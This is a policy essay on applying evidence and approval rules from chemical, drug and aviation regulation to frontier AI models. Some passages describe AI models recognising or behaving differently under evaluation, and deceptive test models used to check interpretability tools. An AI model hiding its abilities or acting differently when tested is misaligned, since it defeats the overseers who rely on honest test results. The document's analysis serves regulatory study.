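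*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and several other researchers, describes how this could work. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. Under the European Code, by contrast, companies choose their own limits. The paper's limits, which are only illustrative, are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The table leaves unclear whether they apply per year or per model.

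Developers could offer technical evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how they trained it. They would also provide evidence about their security, safety culture and emergency plans. The paper suggests testing the tools used to examine a model's internals. Testers would give the developer perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, including some that researchers had trained to deceive. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining the models' internal activity. This would check whether a tool worked before anyone relied on it, although staged deception may be easier to find than real deception.

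A limit of 1 in 100,000 is very demanding. The untested product in the worked example would need six negative results in a row, from independent tests, to get its probability of hazard that low. If all six tests miss the same problem, for example because the model can tell when someone is testing it, they provide no more evidence than one.

Critics of Wasil's proposal objected that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced model would look like, so a literal burden of proof would amount to a ban on AI development. They also feared that a looser version would produce thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford, or proofs of a narrow property with little bearing on safety.

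One answer is to impose a "burden of evidence" instead of a burden of proof. A company might meet it by showing that it had put a stated amount of effort into attacking its own model and found no problems. This avoids the ban by keeping the burden of production but dropping most of the burden of persuasion. A company with weak or ambiguous evidence could still go ahead unless somebody also set a standard for how good the evidence had to be.

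Wasil proposed letting regulators accept many kinds of evidence, including facts about how a company trained the model, and having them err on the side of caution until researchers had worked out what evidence was enough. This might amount to a temporary ban on the most capable models, but it would not ban all AI, because the developer of a weak model can argue that the model cannot do serious harm. Going by METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, a regulator that asked only whether risk was probably low could have approved the company's July models, while one that required proof beyond reasonable doubt would have had to refuse.

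Another objection is that strict rules would slow careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. Within one market, strict rules could instead favor careful developers, because they already have much of the evidence they would need. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The objection is much stronger across borders. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026, so a rule that delayed American developers by a month or two would leave most of their lead intact, but a two-year delay would not. This is a reason to want an international agreement, which Uuk reports the EU is again seeking.

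A third worry is that developers would assess their own work, as they largely do under current laws. In November 2026 the think tank The Future Society and others complained in an open letter that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power. *Affirmative safety* would have regulators set the limits, which would address part of the problem. Someone independent would still have to check the evidence, and for now companies control most of the access needed to do so.

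### Calls for a ban

Some people want the burden of proof to apply before anyone builds the system. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

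This puts the burden of persuasion on the people who want to build such a system, but the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether a consensus exists. It also requires evidence about a system that doesn't exist and that nobody would be allowed to build for testing. Scientists would have to reason from theory or by read-across from much weaker models. Supporters can reply that it might be too late to test a superintelligent system once it has been built.

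Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

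A ban based on traits would still need rules about the evidence for whether a given model has the trait. If prosecutors had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, an untested model would in effect be legal. If developers had to disprove it, the law would again have to define what counts as proof. Either rule could determine whether a real model is legal, such as Claude Mythos 5, whose upper limit METR could not find.

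### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom's demand for empirical analysis is part of a wider argument over "evidence-based" AI policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should be based on evidence, but warn that insisting on strong evidence before acting can delay useful rules for years. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used this tactic when they paid to create doubt about the harm their products did and then cited that doubt as a reason not to regulate. The researchers add that the evidence about AI is lopsided, because companies control access to their models and choose what to publish, and because some harms are harder to measure than others.

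They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, having risks assessed both by the company and by outsiders, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Few of these aims restrict what a company may sell. They found that the EU, the United States, China and four other governments all had substantial room to adopt more of the 15.

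The tobacco comparison has the same flaw as the European collection of late lessons, since both use dangers that we now know were real. It shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that AI companies are doing so or that a particular AI danger exists. The remedy, testing, doesn't depend on the comparison because it can be worthwhile under either kind of default.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, arguing that policy should rest on evidence and help produce it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani also helped write the expert report that led to SB 53, and several of the report's recommendations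 are now law in California.

Governments have to decide what to do while they wait for more information. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped to write, has called this the "evidence dilemma" since its first full edition in January 2025. Acting early may lock in useless or unnecessary measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The second edition, in February 2026, repeated the point and added that testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise a test. Waiting may therefore bring less clarity than governments hope for.

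Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments should restrict AI development on such uncertain grounds. In 2024 they argued that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Unlike Zeiger and Margolin, who had their 100 random chemicals, forecasters have no past cases to count, and they have no accepted theory for calculating the chance. They rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

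In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that limit harm wherever it comes from. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters and the security of the recipient's computer.

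They support gathering evidence and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself. Narayanan was also one of Bommasani's co-authors. They disagree with Wasil about what the default should be while evidence is missing. He would hold back a powerful model until somebody had shown it to be safe, whereas they would generally allow it and strengthen society's defences.

Resilience works even against dangers that nobody has listed. A hospital with good backups, for example, can survive a kind of attack that no test covered. But the defences must be ready in time. An email filter can improve after the first wave of fraud, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen may arrive after many people have died, and a developer can't take back a model whose weights it has published. For those dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on their forecast that change will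 be slow, and a government that doubts the forecast has reason to ask for evidence before release.

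## What a "no data, no market" rule would require for AI

Under a "no data, no market" rule for AI, a developer could not release a model until it had filed evidence about each danger on an official list. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), a blog post, presents this as a thought experiment. Companies would register systems such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, test them using agreed protocols, and share data and costs, as chemical companies do under REACH. The post doesn't settle who would check the results or what would happen to a company that filed bad results.

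*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the usual reason for putting the burden on developers, which is that they hold most of the information. It takes the point from a judge's 1995 dissent, written when New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. But nobody yet has this information about an untested danger, so the rule also has to make developers produce it.

| Part of the rule | REACH | A possible version for AI |
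|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One tonne a year per company | Training compute as a first screen, then a quick capability test |
| Required tests | A fixed list for each tonnage band | A fixed list for each danger |
| Substitutes | Read-across, computer predictions, waivers | Results from a related model, if the developer shows that the differences don't matter |
| Checker | ECHA, which checks quality in a sample after sale | An agency or auditors who read every file before release |
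| Penalty | National penalties, but no loss of registration for bad data | Limits on access, then suspension |
| Expiry | No fixed date | After a material change, and after a set time |
| Existing products | Deadlines up to 2018 | Deadlines for models that developers host themselves |

### What would trigger the rule

Tonnage is a stand-in for exposure. Existing AI laws use *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability and therefore for hazard. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so the rule could apply early. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation assumed models improve mainly through ever-larger *pretraining*, the phase in which they learn from huge amounts of data, and that events had undermined this assumption. A developer can also get better results by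 letting a model compute for longer over each answer, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

The number of users is the closest match to tonnage. A threshold based on it would suit harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not biological weapons, where one user could be enough. A model that only its developer's staff use might also never reach the threshold.

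A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to know whether it meets the threshold. An inexpensive screening test can help by identifying which models need full testing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

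### Tests and permitted substitutes

REACH can specify which tests it requires because toxicologists have agreed on protocols for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that there is less agreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. How to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is less disputed. Just Security points out that a model either exploits a software vulnerability or doesn't, whereas people disagree about how to measure help with a bioweapon. But even in cybersecurity, a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability.

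Tests also need pass marks. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major jurisdiction has set an equivalent limit for high-risk AI, and that existing AI standards deal almost entirely with companies' processes. It calls for acceptable failure rates to be set through public deliberation, since some uses have no accident record from which to derive them.

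AI evaluators don't know how often their tests miss a dangerous model, because they have few models known to be dangerous on which to check the tests. Toxicologists can compare a quick test with long studies of the same chemicals. Those studies have faults too, and Stoykova's *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* stresses the scientific limits of using animals. But toxicologists have had decades of results in which to look for those faults.

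If the rule allowed no substitutes for new tests, developers would have to repeat every test after each small update. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which uses REACH as one of its examples, proposes an official register of frontier models. Developers could group models into families and keep full records only for the most capable member in each measurable respect. This is a cautious form of read-across, because it applies results from stronger models to weaker ones. Applying an old model's clean result to a stronger successor is much riskier, because the successor may have abilities that the old model lacked.

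After retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, an AI developer could follow the steps that aviation uses for reusing software tools that engineers need for certifying aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes these rules. If nothing has changed, the tool keeps its approval. If only the setting it is used in has changed, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis identifies which evidence still holds and which tests the applicant must repeat.

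The procedure also largely settles when approval should expire, because approval lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that the evidence still applies. A time limit would still be useful, since users may find better ways to draw out an unchanged model's abilities. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their entries twice a year.

### Who would check, and with what penalty

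An AI regulator would have far fewer files to check than ECHA. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names three American companies with a clear lead and a handful of other frontier developers in the United States and China. With enough expert staff, the regulator could read every file before the model is released.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls on Congress to create a security review agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors. A third possibility is a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration might soon converge on this model.

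Any of these bodies could become too close to the companies it checks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, relies heavily on fees from drug companies and has to report to them on how it spends the money. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this as a serious weakness. It adds that a body that checks AI would probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products it might have to examine.

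The study found that fines are often a routine expense for large technology firms, whereas a drug company can't sell a new drug without approval. The FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. McKernon and colleagues would make fines a percentage of turnover and require businesses to check that any model they use is on the register. But their register sets no safety standards, and developers would only have to submit the results of whatever tests they had done. A developer that had done no tests could apparently register its model and leave that part of the entry blank.

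Governments can cut off access to a *hosted* model, which runs on computers its developer controls. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. According to Rasser, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic said that the department's letter contained no specific details of the danger. Rasser proposes a standard process for judging such claims, with remedies short of a shutdown.

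### Models already released

A regulator could give hosted models a deadline, as REACH did for old chemicals, and suspend those whose developers missed it. Suspension doesn't work for published weights, because people keep their copies. McKernon and colleagues would set the bar for registration above the models already in use when they wrote. The US government finished a framework for reviewing new models in August 2026 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release.

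A government could still forbid companies to sell services built on an untested open model, which would reduce the model's use but wouldn't stop a determined attacker. It could also run the missing tests itself, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do so. A bad result would come too late to recall the model, but it would show which defences need work and how closely to examine the developer's next release.

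### Where AI is harder to test, and where it is easier

A toxicologist can assume that a solvent will behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment that checks for this difference. The researchers told a model that advancing its capabilities was central to its purpose, then told it whether it was in an evaluation or deployment stage, and compared how often harmful requests succeeded in each. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the model's ordinary test results, but a small gap would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because a model could recognise both stages as parts of the same test.

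AI can also do harm before anyone sells it. A research and development exemption like the one in REACH would exempt the period before sale when a developer's staff use its newest model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looks for precedents in the rules that apply to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides before they are marketed. The rules for biological agents seem the closest match. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must register, say who has access and accept inspections, even if they sell nothing.

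The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would extend the rule to training in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments before starting them, and eventually perhaps need permission. Before training, though, a developer can only forecast what the model will do. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, sees more promise in testing an internal model before its developer uses it to build a successor (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026). The developer would then have a model to test, but Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model was safe enough.

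In other ways AI is much easier to test than a chemical. A cancer study in rats takes two years, while many automated tests of a model take days, and an evaluator can repeat them thousands of times without harming an animal. The evaluator can also test an exact copy of the product, so they do not need to divide a result by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats. Trials that measure how much a model helps real people are slower, and they again require extrapolation, because the participants may not resemble the people who would misuse the model.

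### Approval before release

The best-known system of approval before release began as a response to an unassessed hazard. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a new liquid form of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency had 60 days to object, until a 1962 law gave it 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

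*Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts this history, proposes a system for AI based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs:

1. Before training a model above a compute threshold, the developer gets permission by submitting its plans, a forecast of the model's capabilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
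3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its use and for monitoring it afterwards.

The regulator would write the list of requirements during the model's development, so it could add any danger that early results suggested. The plan's main weakness is its need for a complete list and a reliable experiment for each requirement. *Certified Safe* names both among its major challenges, along with companies using models internally without permission. An aircraft regulator can draw on a long record of crashes and on known physical limits, but an AI regulator has no equivalent.

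The AI Now study concludes that the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, such as software that reads medical scans, because a regulator can test whether a product does its stated job safely. For a general-purpose model, it may be impossible to list the possible harms in advance. The study also credits the FDA with making companies find out how their drugs work, and argues that AI developers should show benefits as well as safety. Many participants said that AI does not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form."

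Regulating applications misses people who use a general model to plan an attack, because they will not seek approval. It also does not cover a developer's internal use. The approach is therefore strongest for ordinary products and weakest for the dangers listed in most frontier policies.

Aviation's software rules have a similar limit. Engineers must trace every requirement to a test and every piece of code to a requirement, and an inspector objects to code without a requirement even if it works. No one can do this for a model that learned its behaviour from data. Zietsman therefore suggests applying the method to the written instructions and policies that govern an AI system. This would expose vague or outdated instructions, but even a complete document would not guarantee that the model follows it. In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) agree that regulators cannot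 audit AI against rules as they do earlier technologies, but they would adapt the expert agency rather than abandon it.

In the United States, the idea gained support in 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", and in October Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system would be constitutional. The AI Now study warns that American courts have become less willing to let agencies interpret vague laws, so Congress would have to specify the regulator's powers.

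*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It also predicts that large companies would handle the paperwork better than startups and open-source developers. The harm from delay is a good reason to keep reviews short, which quick tests make possible. The objection about startups is weaker if the threshold for review is high enough to exempt most of them, though the rule would still affect anyone publishing a large open model.

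Requiring approval also gives the government power over companies it dislikes. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI regulator to punish politically disfavoured firms. The liberal Center for American Progress fears the same from the Trump administration's reviews, and wants disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. Published criteria would also help, because a company could then show a court that it had met them.

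### Staged release

A regulator can also let a few people use a model first and widen access as the evidence comes in. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes two ways of doing this in medical and research software. In a *shadow deployment*, the model runs alongside the existing system, and staff record its answers without acting on them. In a *limited rollout*, a small group uses the answers under close monitoring, and the organisation decides beforehand what results would make it stop.

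On June 26, 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of trusted partners, whom it had identified to officials. By July 8 the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Trump's executive order had said it did not create mandatory licensing, and described companies voluntarily giving the government up to 30 days of early access. An earlier draft had said 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* considers longer than a whole product cycle.

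The launch had the stages but no public criteria for moving from one to the next, so outsiders can't tell what officials learned in those twelve days. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

A limited release can reveal common failures but may miss rare ones. Suppose trusted customers give a model 10,000 independent and representative tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if the public gave it 10 million tasks a day. Monitoring therefore has to continue after full launch. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests borrowing from systems that collect reports of drug side effects and aviation incidents. It recommends separating aviation-style reports from legal liability, which should make people more willing to file them.

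### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer wants to release a new hosted model. Outside experts spent a month trying to use it for cyberattacks, with strong elicitation, and it stayed far below the danger threshold. For biology, the developer cites its previous model's score of 35% on a test where 60% counts as dangerous. But nobody has given the new model that test, and it scores 12 points higher than the previous model on general science questions. Nobody has tested it on unsupervised work lasting several days, either.

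| Evidence | Strict rule | Staged-release rule | Evidentiary default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse: thorough negative finding | Accept | Open to everyone | No test needed |
| Biology: result from the old model | Test the new model first | Block risky biology questions until the test is done | Allow |
| Long autonomous work: nothing | Test first | Start with short tasks for selected customers | Allow |
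| Result | No release yet | Limited release | Full release |

Under the strict rule, the developer could probably supply the missing biology data within weeks by running the old test on the new model. Testing autonomous work might take much longer, because METR has already run out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of some models. A regulator that insisted on a conclusive test could keep the model off the market indefinitely, even for customers who only want help writing a letter.

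The staged-release rule would let those customers use the model. The developer could limit unsupervised work to an hour, examine the records, and then extend the limit if nothing serious went wrong or cut off access if something did. This would produce evidence about autonomous work that is hard to get in a laboratory, though a model that behaves well for an hour may still behave badly over several days.

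Under an evidentiary default, the developer could release everything at once. The month of cyber testing would make no legal difference, because a competitor that had tested nothing could release its model on the same day.

The staged rule works best for autonomous work, but it is a poor way to learn about biological weapons. Selected customers are unlikely to try to build one, so months of use without incident would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do. The possible loss is also large and permanent, so a regulator should withhold the model even at a low probability of hazard. A sensible regulator would therefore require the biology test before allowing access to the model's biology capabilities, and would use experience with short tasks to decide how far to extend autonomous work.

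These limits would not hold if the developer published the weights, because users could remove the biology filter and run the model for as long as they liked. If the developer wanted to publish, the regulator would have to choose between the strict rule and the evidentiary default, unless the developer agreed to host the model first and publish the weights later. All three rules also start too late if they apply only at release, because the developer's own staff may have been giving the model unsupervised work for months by then.
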